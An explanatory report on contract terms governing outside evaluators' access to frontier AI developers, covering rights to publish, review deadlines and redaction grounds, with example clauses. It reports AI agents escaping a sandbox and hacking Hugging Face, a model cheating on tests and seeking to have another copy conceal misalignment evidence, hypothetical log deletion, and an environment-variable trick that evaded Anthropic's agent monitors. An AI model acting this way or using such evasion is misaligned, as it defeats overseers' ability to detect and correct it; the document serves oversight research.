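# Contract Terms to Protect the Independence of Outside AI Researchers

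## Access agreements and how their terms can shape findings

An access agreement is the contract, or the set of program terms, under which a company that builds an AI model (the developer) lets an outside person or organization (the evaluator) study things it keeps from the public. Those things might be an unreleased model, the software the developer uses to monitor its own AI agents, or the records of a training run. Without evaluators, the public would have to rely on developers' own claims about the safety of their products.

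Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often submit to outside evaluation without any law requiring it. This gives developers more bargaining power over the terms, because an evaluator who rejects them cannot study the model.

The outside organizations that sign these agreements are mostly small and specialized. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. Apollo Research looks for scheming, an AI model covertly working against its developer. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes the internal workings of models. The terms also cover the organizations' individual employees. Under the agreement set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who comes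 in, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

Developers have good reasons to want terms that limit what evaluators publish. Some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both as reasons for not publishing everything. An evaluator who publishes a working method for escaping a developer's controls does harm, even if the research is independent. But a clause written to protect secrets can also protect the developer from embarrassment, and the wording often doesn't make clear in advance which it will do.

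### Kinds of access

The simplest kind of access is an ordinary account. A researcher pays for the released model, accepts the same terms of service as any customer, and publishes without showing anyone a draft. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model is capable of, and that query limits can leave an evaluator with too few results for sound statistics. The findings also come after the release, when users already have the model.

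In a research credit program, a researcher applies and the developer grants free or discounted use of its models, usually ones already on sale. The researcher sees little more than a paying customer does, but the developer can turn down the application or decline to renew the grant.

Under a confidential testing agreement, the developer lets an evaluator query a model before its release, and the evaluator promises not to disclose what it learns except as the agreement permits. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The level of access varies widely. With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access covers the whole system, including the ability to retrain it. The time allowed also varies,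 and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Confidential testing can take place independently of model releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. They also gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then prepared a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

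Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why tests of a finished model leave a good deal out. A model can do harm inside the company long before anyone outside has used it. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model. For example, it matters whether the developer's monitors cover every place where the model runs and how staff respond to alarms.

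In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer, usually on its premises, with access to some internal systems, staff and documents. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear plants, banks and meat processing plants. Embedded evaluators can ask engineers directly about unexpected findings. They will also come across secrets by accident, so their agreement has to cover matters that a testing contract can leave out, such as what they may repeat from conversations with staff.

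The most detailed proposals for such agreements are in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026). Its eight authors come from GovAI (an AI governance research organization), the policy group Pour Demain, the Harvard Kennedy School and Stanford University. The paper recommends that developers begin hosting embedded assessments now and open at least three areas to them: the monitoring of AI agents that the developer uses internally, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It also recommends that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and that there be a clear process for escalating serious concerns, to the developer's board if necessary. Only two short pilots were available as evidence, so much of the case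 rests on analogy with older industries, and nobody has yet tried the whole design.

### The agreements of 2026

METR carried out the first of those pilots in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities.

The second followed a summer incident in which OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their sandbox, a sealed environment, and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August studying how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. They published their account on August 26 as METR's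 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators in an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators at his company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates Altman's pledge to September 12. According to Charnock and colleagues, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support for the idea.

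Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that a METR team had started work with employee-like access, to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices and publish the results. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators. The details of Apollo Research's part come from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and those for Goodfire and METR come from the passages of OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

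| Evaluator | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls, in training, evaluation and internal use |
| Goodfire | Not public | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, through analysis of the models' internals |
| METR | Not public | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a second assessment would test its monitoring systems |
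| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception |

METR and OpenAI have agreed only on the outline of their second assessment. It would follow a stress test of the same kind, which METR and Redwood Research ran for three weeks and METR published in October. Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that some researchers think the whole pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge.

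### How terms change what the public learns

Suppose an evaluator, three weeks into an engagement, finds that in about one run out of fifty, an unreleased model deletes entries from its own activity log after breaking a rule. Even if nobody lies, the public could learn exactly that, something much vaguer, or nothing.

Most bluntly, an agreement can **block** a finding. The developer might hold a veto over the report, or the contract might bar publication of a class of results from the start. Transluce's agreement lets it work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce had found the log-deleting model, the full account would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public report would cover only released models. That is better than silence, because somebody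 with authority over the company would know. But outsiders most need reports on the models they can't test themselves. A right to publish is meant to prevent this kind of blocking by letting the evaluator release its conclusions without the developer's consent.

A right to publish is worth less if the developer controls when the report comes out. The developer may ask to see the draft, then ask for time to repair the flaw, then ask to see the revised draft, and so delay a report that it never formally refuses. The first two requests can be reasonable, because a flaw that attackers could use is a good reason to wait. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September included time to fix findings before publication. Without an end date, though, the warning about the log-deleting model may appear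 after the developer has released or replaced that model, too late to affect a decision it might have changed. The proposed remedy is a time limit on pre-publication review, the period in which the developer may read a report before the public does.

Suppose next that the report comes out on time, but the developer has removed the evidence. It cut the log excerpts because they reveal how the monitoring works, and the figure of one in fifty because it would reveal the number of test runs. It also cut any description of the training stage at which the behavior began. All that remains is a statement that the evaluator observed some concerning behavior, which is true but almost useless to the reader. Transluce acknowledges that redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information could limit its ability to share the full evidence for its claims.

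Two contract terms together help protect an evaluator's findings from the developer's influence. One limits redaction, the removal of information at the developer's request or demand, to a short list of grounds and leaves the evaluator with editorial control, the right to decide what its report concludes and how to word it. The other is a materiality statement, in which the evaluator tells readers whether redactions or a refusal of access affected its conclusions. This statement cannot restore redacted evidence, but it does keep readers from assuming that the evaluator had no evidence because the report shows none.

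Evidence from conversations needs separate treatment. An engineer may mention over lunch that the log-deleting began after a particular change to training, and the evaluator may have no document that shows this. The proposed solution is attestation, in which the developer formally confirms a fact that an evaluator has learned informally from staff.

Unlike the routes above, which act on an existing finding, a **narrow scope** prevents the finding from being made. If the agreement covers how a model answers questions but not how it treats its logs, the evaluator never opens the logs, and its report is still accurate about everything it covers. In the Hugging Face investigation, the agreed scope covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not the root causes of their behavior. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the main model involved or directly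 access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so little capacity that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Even generous terms can let the developer set the limits. METR will set its own priorities in its alignment assessment at OpenAI, but only within one training run and an agreed level of access.

Narrow scope is harder to detect than redaction because readers can see a blacked-out paragraph, but a report doesn't show which questions nobody asked. One proposed remedy is preregistration, in which the evaluator deposits a dated study plan before it knows the results. If the plan included examining logs that the report never mentions, readers can notice the omission. Another is to disclose limits on access. For example, OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond the original terms, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what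 OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Neither measure requires a developer to grant access, but a proposal by Charnock and colleagues would add some pressure to do so. Under it, evaluators should receive any further access they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, and the developer should share that reason with them.

The last of these effects, **softening to keep access**, does not require a contract clause. An evaluator may have a finding, the evidence for it and a contractual right to publish, but still weaken its wording because it hopes to get access again next year. For example, "the model deletes its logs" becomes "the model showed occasional irregularities in record-keeping." The developer never asked for the change and may never learn of it. This effect is the hardest to demonstrate, since the first wording exists only in a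 draft or in somebody's head.

Transluce's six weeks will end around the middle of January, and it and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment, though they haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the next one, which could create pressure to soften its findings. This is a reason to want protection that doesn't depend on the evaluator's character, though it isn't evidence that Transluce will soften anything. Its work has barely begun, and it has promised to be open about its terms.

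Part of that protection would be a promise by the developer not to cut off access because of an unfavorable finding. For researchers who work through ordinary accounts, the equivalent is a safe harbor, a developer's promise not to sue or suspend people for good-faith work within stated rules. Money creates the same temptation, which the proposed terms address through independence rules and disclosure. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies the devices and workspace.

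## The right to publish findings

An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can publish a report if the developer reads it and gives permission. Alternatively, a contract signed before the work begins can give the evaluator the right to publish without consent. The two arrangements often look alike from outside because both end with a report on the evaluator's website. The outcome differs only when the developer dislikes the report, because it can then block publication unless the evaluator has the right to publish.

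METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful case because METR told readers what OpenAI had given it: a version of the model without the usual safeguards, the raw chains of thought, and an account of incidents inside the company. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated on test tasks more often than any public model it had run in the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It also reported that the incidents OpenAI described included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment.

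OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. They had an informal understanding with METR that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR changed none of its conclusions after their review. But METR warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anyone with access to a released model can check it for cheating again, but METR knew about the concealment attempts only because OpenAI disclosed them, so OpenAI could have kept them out of the text.

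OpenAI allowed an unflattering finding to be published, which counts in its favor. But published findings are weak evidence of how a developer uses its veto, because the public would not see any report it blocked.

### From silence to free publication

In the earlier example, an unreleased model deletes entries from its own log. If the contract keeps everything confidential, the public never learns that an evaluation took place. If it allows only a notice, the public learns that an evaluator spent some weeks at the company studying how its models keep records, but not what the evaluator found. A summary written by the developer may mention the deletions, but the developer chooses the wording and can leave out how often they happened.

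A contract that requires approval lets the evaluator publish in its own words only if the developer agrees, which it has no duty to do. Under limited review, the evaluator may publish without approval, and the developer may remove only information it identifies as protected by the contract. Finally, a contract may let the evaluator publish freely once the model is released, without showing the developer a draft. This is the most generous clause for a model that reaches the market, but the evaluator gets no right to publish if the developer never releases the model.

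Charnock and colleagues sort public disclosure by how much readers learn. They distinguish four levels:

1. **No information.** The developer receives the findings, and nobody outside need know that the assessment happened.
2. **A statement that the review occurred.** The evaluator names the developer, the purpose and the dates. Readers may wrongly take a company's willingness to host evaluators as a sign that its practices are sound.
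3. **A summary report.** This adds the main findings, the access the evaluator had, the limitations and the recommendations, without the detailed evidence. The two sides may argue over what belongs in it, and a near miss that hurt nobody is easy to drop even if it exposed an important weakness.
4. **A detailed report.** This adds methods, specific findings with their evidence, and unresolved questions, so that readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

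How much a report contains does not determine who controls its publication. A developer can welcome a detailed report and still hold a veto over it, and an evaluator with an unconditional right to publish may release only two paragraphs. Charnock and colleagues recommend the fourth level, but conclude from the engagements so far that clear disclosure commitments and a guarantee that developers cannot block findings matter more than longer reports.

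Charnock and colleagues also describe an exit clause as a compromise for developers who will not give that guarantee. The developer may stop publication of the findings, but the public still learns the purpose and dates of the engagement. This lets the developer reduce a planned third- or fourth-level report to the second level. They think the clause could persuade hesitant companies to take part, though it would also let those companies keep adverse findings from the public. They do not include it in their own list of recommended terms.

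The value of an exit clause depends on public notice that a study exists. Suppose a developer hosts five assessments and blocks the two worst. Without notices, readers see three reassuring reports and assume there were no others. With notices, they can see that two of the five studies have no report and ask why. They still can't tell whether a report was blocked to hide a scandal or to protect a trade secret. The notice works best if the evaluator publishes it at the start, before either side knows the results.

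METR's *Frontier Risk Report* used something weaker. Each of the four participating companies could leave for any reason, with no public trace, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation came closer to an exit clause. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. OpenAI could have reduced the report to little more than that description, though METR and Redwood Research were able to publish a detailed account.

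### What developers told a survey

Developers seldom publish their contracts, so a survey gives the widest view of what they agree to. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them which publication arrangements had applied to outside evaluators' findings from before a model's release. Companies could select every answer that fitted:

- Evaluators may publish independently, without the company's approval, after the model's release.
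- Evaluators may publish independently after company review and possible redaction.
- The company committed in advance to reproduce an independently written report, without redactions, in the model card (the document that accompanies a new model).
- The company publishes the report after review and possible redactions.
- The company provided its own summary of the main findings.
- The findings remain internal.
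- Other.

Three companies returned the survey that July. The December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), repeated the question, and five companies returned that survey.

| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free publication for tests of the released model; approval needed for results from before release; company excerpts and summaries | The same |
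| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Free publication after release; publication after review; unredacted report in the model card; company publishes after review | Free publication after release |
| xAI | No outside testing, so no answer | Publication after review and possible redaction |
| Anthropic | Did not return the survey | Publication after review and possible redaction; company summary |
| Google DeepMind | Did not return the survey | Company summary only |

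OpenAI's answer is the most informative because the company explained it. It selected the most permissive option both times, then added that this applies when evaluators run their own tests on the deployed model, which is roughly the freedom any paying customer has. Evaluators need prior approval to publish results from before release, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards (its name for model cards). Z.ai chose the same permissive option without comment, so its answer may have similar limits.

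In July, Zhipu selected the survey option promising to publish an outsider's report unredacted. Such a promise, made in advance, is a real guarantee. But in the same survey, the company wrote that it *intended* to share its model with organizations it preferred not to name, so nobody could check. By December, it had named a tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, but no longer selected the option promising unredacted publication.

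The most important distinction here is between a contract that lets the developer strike out a trade secret and one that lets it refuse the whole report. The second option on the list, "Company review/possible redaction", covers both. Anthropic and xAI both selected it, and their answers don't show which they meant. Google DeepMind, which named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis among the testers of Gemini 2.5, was clearer and said that it publishes high-level summaries and has the final say over their content.

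These answers are self-reported, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud gave none. The newest edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026. It covers nine companies and again includes questions about outside testing before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Z.ai and, this time, Meta returned the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so xAI's most recent answer is from December 2025.

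### OpenAI's approval clause

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) made public excerpts from the company's agreements with evaluators. The main excerpt allows an evaluator to use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, the evaluator discloses no confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI has reviewed and approved the text in writing. The excerpts do not set a deadline for OpenAI's decision or list grounds for refusal.

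Much of the restriction on publishing comes from the definition of confidential information, which covers OpenAI's "Non-Public Models", their outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date. A release therefore lifts this part of the restriction, though the evaluator still needs written approval.

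But the definition also covers versions and snapshots of a model, and OpenAI gives evaluators early checkpoints (saved copies of a model still in development) as well as launch candidates. Suppose an early checkpoint deletes its logs and OpenAI trains this behavior away before launch. That checkpoint is never released, so the finding about it stays confidential even though the repaired model is on sale under the same name. The public never learns that the training process produced the behavior, which would be worth knowing when judging the next model.

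The contract terms were also confidential, so an evaluator could not describe its restrictions to readers unless OpenAI agreed. OpenAI made some of the terms public by printing the excerpts. One excerpt, apparently from a different form of agreement, is less restrictive. It ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets and lets researchers publish noncommercial work on generally available versions without approval.

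OpenAI says its review is meant to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy. Evaluators sometimes misread logs, and a developer's engineers are well placed to catch such mistakes. But if a developer can withhold approval over accuracy, it has the final say on any disputed fact. It can correct errors without that power by commenting on the draft. If a disagreement remains, Charnock and colleagues suggest printing the developer's objection beside the finding.

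METR published its report on GPT-5 under this arrangement on August 7, 2025, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI did have to approve the text. In its November post, OpenAI said that it reviews and approves such publications, and it listed the GPT-5 report among those published after its review. In its survey answer that winter, OpenAI quoted METR's footnote to the report: "We did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone" because of the review. METR attached the same approval notice to its next report on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that November.

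The terms have since changed, though not always in the same direction. None of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report*, including OpenAI, had a right to approve the public text. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. About a month later, METR was again subject to an approval clause for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Transluce's November 2026 agreement gives OpenAI an advance copy and a right to request redactions, and Transluce describes no approval step.

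### Editorial control, and a subject the evaluator may not write about

Transluce has editorial control over its report. If it judges that an evaluation fails to detect deception, OpenAI cannot change "fails" to "has room for improvement", move the finding to an appendix or insist on a more positive opening. Charnock and colleagues consider full editorial control one of the minimum requirements for an independent evaluator.

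The right to publish lets evaluators choose their own words, but they can still choose to be gentle. METR had more editorial independence in the *Frontier Risk Report* than in earlier engagements, but it told readers that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some judgment calls. For instance, it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Many careful authors would cut such a claim anyway, but METR deserves credit for mentioning the pressure.

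Editorial control is also limited to the subjects the contract allows an evaluator to discuss. Transluce can word its findings about released models as sharply as it likes, but it may not publish any findings about internal-only models.

How much harm the bar does depends on the question being studied. If one of the alignment evaluations that Transluce is examining is badly designed, the fault will probably show up on a released model as well, and Transluce can publish it. The bar is harmful when a test works on today's public model but fails on its successor. A more capable model might, for example, recognize the test and behave well until it ends. This is plausible, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A finding that the tests stop working as models improve would be about the most valuable thing Transluce could learn in six weeks, but it could publish only the part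 about the older model.

Transluce's announcement does not define "internal-only". Under the 2025 contracts, a model's status depended on the proposed publication date, so a finding could become publishable once OpenAI released the model. If the new agreement works the same way, Transluce may only have to wait for the release. If it fixes the status at the time of the assessment, the ban on publishing could continue after the release. It is also unclear whether the ban covers findings from the large set of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, because some of them may come from versions that no customer ever used.

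The problem isn't limited to one pilot. A right to publish about released models is useful, but some of the gravest risks arise before release. METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report focused on AI systems that speed up AI research more than tenfold and AI systems that can keep themselves running outside human control. Either could emerge before a model is public. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research.

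Tying publication to release also has the perverse effect of keeping the most serious findings secret the longest, because the worse a model looks, the more likely the developer is to hold it back. A limited release can have the same effect. The Future of Life Institute describes models in the first half of 2026 that developers judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions, among them Anthropic's Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. If a contract counts every model as non-public until the general public can use it, as OpenAI's did in 2025, selected customers could be using such a model every day while its evaluators still could not publish.

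### Testing the reasons for the bar

Transluce's announcement gives no reason for the restriction, but developers' statements elsewhere suggest several, usually starting with commercial secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, advises that assessors receive only the minimum information necessary and prove beforehand that they can protect it. The Forum's list of what makes an outside assessment effective does not include a right to publish, and the Forum leaves rules for sharing findings to future work.

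Rivals would like to know what an unreleased model can do and how its maker trained it, but evaluators can keep that kind of secret. METR (2026) describes giving each non-public model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", letting only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes, and keeping their code in a separate private copy. These measures protect secrets inside METR, but a published finding could still reveal them. A sentence such as "an internal model concealed rule-breaking from its monitors" gives a competitor very little, while a table of the model's benchmark scores may give away a good deal, so secrecy justifies withholding the table but not the sentence.

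Security is a stronger reason to restrict publication of some findings than others. A trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards is most dangerous when the public can use the model. Outsiders can't query an internal-only model, so publishing its weaknesses is, if anything, safer. But a flaw in the surrounding systems, such as a hole in the developer's monitoring, may last through several generations of models, and an intruder or a misbehaving agent could exploit it. That is a reason to fix the flaw before publishing the finding.

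A developer might also object that it is unfair to publish findings about an unfinished model, but this objection fails once employees or other AI agents rely on the model for real work, because the checkpoint is then the deployed system. The Frontier Model Forum argues that open-ended tests are most valuable on models that are deployed or nearly so, because the findings then reflect real capabilities and not accidents of development. This is right for claims about a product, and an evaluator who describes a half-trained checkpoint as if it were the product misleads people. Labeling the findings with a date and model version would remove most of the remaining unfairness.

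The practical argument for limiting publication is harder to answer. Developers host these assessments voluntarily, and some would refuse rather than have their internal models discussed in public, so a partly published study is better than none. METR makes a version of this argument in defending its own restricted terms, saying that evaluators can work out methods now without the added friction of formal oversight.

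There is good evidence, however, that outside researchers need not give up publication to get access to unreleased systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded publicly that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them highly robust. Few findings about unreleased systems could be more sensitive, and OpenAI was one of the companies that agreed to the terms. All four companies, though, could redact or anonymize facts about themselves, and could withdraw without the public knowing. Their agreement still weakens the case for a flat ban on publication, which blocks even findings that the developer would have been willing to release after reading them.

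### Wording for a strong clause

The following example wording is not taken from an existing contract. It assumes that the agreement has a separate clause on the developer's review of drafts.

> The Evaluator may publish its findings and conclusions without the Developer's consent. This right covers every model, version and system that the Evaluator studied, whether or not the Developer has released it. The Evaluator alone decides its report's conclusions and wording. The Developer may remove information only on the grounds, and within the time, that the review clause allows. If the Developer withholds details because a model is unreleased, the Evaluator may publish them when the Developer releases the model or twelve months after the study ends, whichever comes first. The Evaluator may at any time disclose that the study took place, its purpose, its dates and the text of this clause. These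 rights continue if either party ends the agreement.

| Phrase | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| "without the Developer's consent" | A veto, including the quiet kind in which the developer never answers a request for approval |
| "every model, version and system" | The loss of findings about a checkpoint that the developer repaired or abandoned before launch |
| "whether or not the Developer has released it" | A bar on internal-only models, like the one in Transluce's agreement |
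| "alone decides what its report concludes and how to word it" | Edits to tone, emphasis or conclusions in the name of accuracy |
| "only on the grounds, and within the time" | A review that turns into an approval step because any non-public fact is reason enough to cut |
| "twelve months after the study ends" | Permanent secrecy for a model that the developer never releases |
| "at any time disclose that the study took place" | A silent exit |
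| "the text of this clause" | Confidential contract terms that keep readers from learning what the evaluator agreed to |
| "continue if either party ends the agreement" | A developer that reads a bad draft and cancels the contract |

The twelve-month period would cause arguments because it is a guess at how long the details of an unreleased model stay commercially valuable, and a developer could reasonably ask for more time for a new training method. The clause's distinction between a conclusion and its details would also be disputed, because it is sometimes hard to draw. For example, the conclusion "The model can design a working cyberattack on a power grid" discloses a capability even without the details.

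None of the agreements described above goes this far, and a developer is most likely to strike out the second sentence, which covers unreleased models. An evaluator that has to give up that sentence should keep the sixth, which covers disclosing that the study took place. Readers would then at least know that someone had studied the developer's systems and under what restrictions, and they could ask why they had heard nothing more.

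## Developer review before publication: time limits and redactions

Agreements that give the evaluator a right to publish usually still let the developer read the report first. The developer can then catch mistakes, but it also learns how bad the report is while the contract still lets it ask for changes. The developer's influence over the published report depends on how long the review may last and what it may remove.

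### A review clause from delivery to publication

The following clause, also an example, could accompany the publishing clause above. Its time limits are guesses at what both sides could accept.

> The Evaluator will deliver its draft to the Developer's named contact. Within 21 days of delivery, the Developer may send factual corrections and request redactions, identifying each passage and the listed ground for redacting it. The Evaluator will consider every correction but need not adopt it. The Evaluator will remove material that falls within a listed ground and describe in general terms what it removed. The Developer may not request a redaction because a finding is unfavorable. If the Developer sends nothing within 21 days, its silence counts as consent to publication. If the Evaluator revises the draft, the Developer may review only the new text and has 7 days to do so. If a passage would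 help someone exploit an unrepaired security flaw, the Developer may delay that passage for up to 45 more days while the Evaluator publishes the rest.

Delivery of the draft starts the 21-day review period. If the period started only when the developer accepted the draft as complete, the developer could postpone it indefinitely by repeatedly asking for a missing appendix. A named contact also prevents disputes about whether the draft reached the right person.

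Developers' corrections can improve a report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR clarified some wording and improved a method after Anthropic commented on their draft. The Hugging Face investigation gained even more from review. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had planned two days at OpenAI, and that OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that they could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. In both cases the developer knew something the evaluators didn't. The example clause lets the evaluator decide on each correction, because it can be hard to tell from a margin note whether the developer is pointing out a factual error or reading the evidence differently.

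The developer must identify the passage it wants redacted and state the grounds for each request. For example, if the developer asks to remove a command because it would switch off a monitor, the evaluator can check that claim. The evaluator may then accept the redaction, offer a substitute such as "a single command", or contest the request. A request to "remove section 4 for confidentiality" is too vague to answer in this way. The two sides also need some way to settle disputes over contested requests.

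Suppose the clause did not say what happens if the developer fails to respond. The evaluator sends its draft on March 1 and hears on March 20 that the legal team needs longer. In April its contact at the developer is on leave. By June the developer has replaced the model and correctly points out that the draft describes a system no longer in use. The developer has never refused permission, but if the contract requires its approval, the evaluator would break the contract by publishing, so the delay works as a veto. If the contract gives the developer only a chance to comment, the evaluator could argue that a reasonable time has passed, but it might have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether a court agrees.

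If a developer promises to reply to a draft by day 21 and doesn't, it has broken its promise, but the contract may still not allow the evaluator to publish on day 22. A deemed consent term, under which silence counts as agreement, removes that doubt.

The rule on revised drafts closes another loophole. Evaluators change their text in response to the developer's comments, and if every change restarted the full review period, even helpful comments could prolong the review.

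A very short review period also causes problems, because lawyers with two days to read a long technical report will probably ask to cut whatever they haven't had time to understand. But Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish at least quarterly, and a 60-day review would take up two-thirds of a quarter.

### Deadlines in practice

The terms that evaluators have described in public rarely include a time limit. Transluce says that OpenAI will receive its report before release, but doesn't say how long the review will last or what happens if OpenAI fails to respond. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 have no deadline for approval either. METR's redaction statements for its recent work at Anthropic describe what the company could remove, but not how long it had to decide.

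Publication dates suggest that reviews can be quick. METR's longest study at Anthropic ended on October 29, 2026, and METR published on November 5. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato mentions an interim report that OpenAI received on August 1, 2025, six days before METR published. The developers may have seen drafts earlier, so these intervals don't measure the reviews exactly, but they show that a large developer can clear a sensitive report within about a week of the work ending or of seeing an interim version. OpenAI had its own reason to finish on time, since it launched GPT-5 the day METR's report came out, whereas a contractual deadline matters most when the developer would rather the report not be published.

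Constantin reports that OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessors would delay publication to give developers time to fix the problems found. The principles, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, would also let developers request redactions.

A flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring during the March pilot shows why a developer may need time to fix a problem before publication. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors covered only traffic that Anthropic's software labeled as coming from Claude Code, its coding agent. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, relabeled an agent's traffic so that the monitors no longer covered it. Anyone who read that description before Anthropic closed the gap, including an AI agent with web access, would have known how to evade the monitors. OpenAI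 also wants assessors to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and publishing a jailbreak that still works is just as unsafe.

But some problems are much harder to fix than others. An engineer may be able to correct a labeling error in an afternoon. If a model deceives its testers, the developer may have to retrain it, and may not know how to remove the behavior. Requiring researchers to wait for a fix before publishing any finding would therefore keep the hardest problems secret the longest. It would also delay findings that no attacker could use. Customers who know that a model sometimes lies about its work can protect themselves by checking that work, and they need this warning most before the model is fixed.

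The example clause postpones only the passage that would help an attacker, and only until a fixed date. During the 45 days, METR could have published that a gap in Anthropic's monitoring let some agent traffic escape review, while leaving out the variable. If the developer finishes the repair in time, the evaluator can add that to the report, but the original finding should stay because readers need to know that the flaw existed and how long it lasted.

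### Three sets of grounds for redaction

How soon readers see a report, and how much of it, depends on the time limits for review and the permitted grounds for redaction. The sets of grounds under discussion differ a great deal.

The narrowest set of grounds would allow redactions for **security and privacy only**, so it wouldn't protect trade secrets. The developer could remove a working attack, instructions that would help someone build a weapon, or personal information. Privacy matters more in an embedded assessment than in an ordinary test, because internal messaging channels mix safety discussions with employees' personal affairs.

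**Amodei's four grounds** for redaction come from the September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. They cover information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and they exclude redactions made because a finding is unfavorable. Legally privileged material is mostly confidential communication between a company and its lawyers. Developers have reason to be careful with legal papers, since Charnock and colleagues warn that documents such as incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. Third-party confidential material is information the developer has promised someone else, such as a customer or data supplier, to keep confidential.

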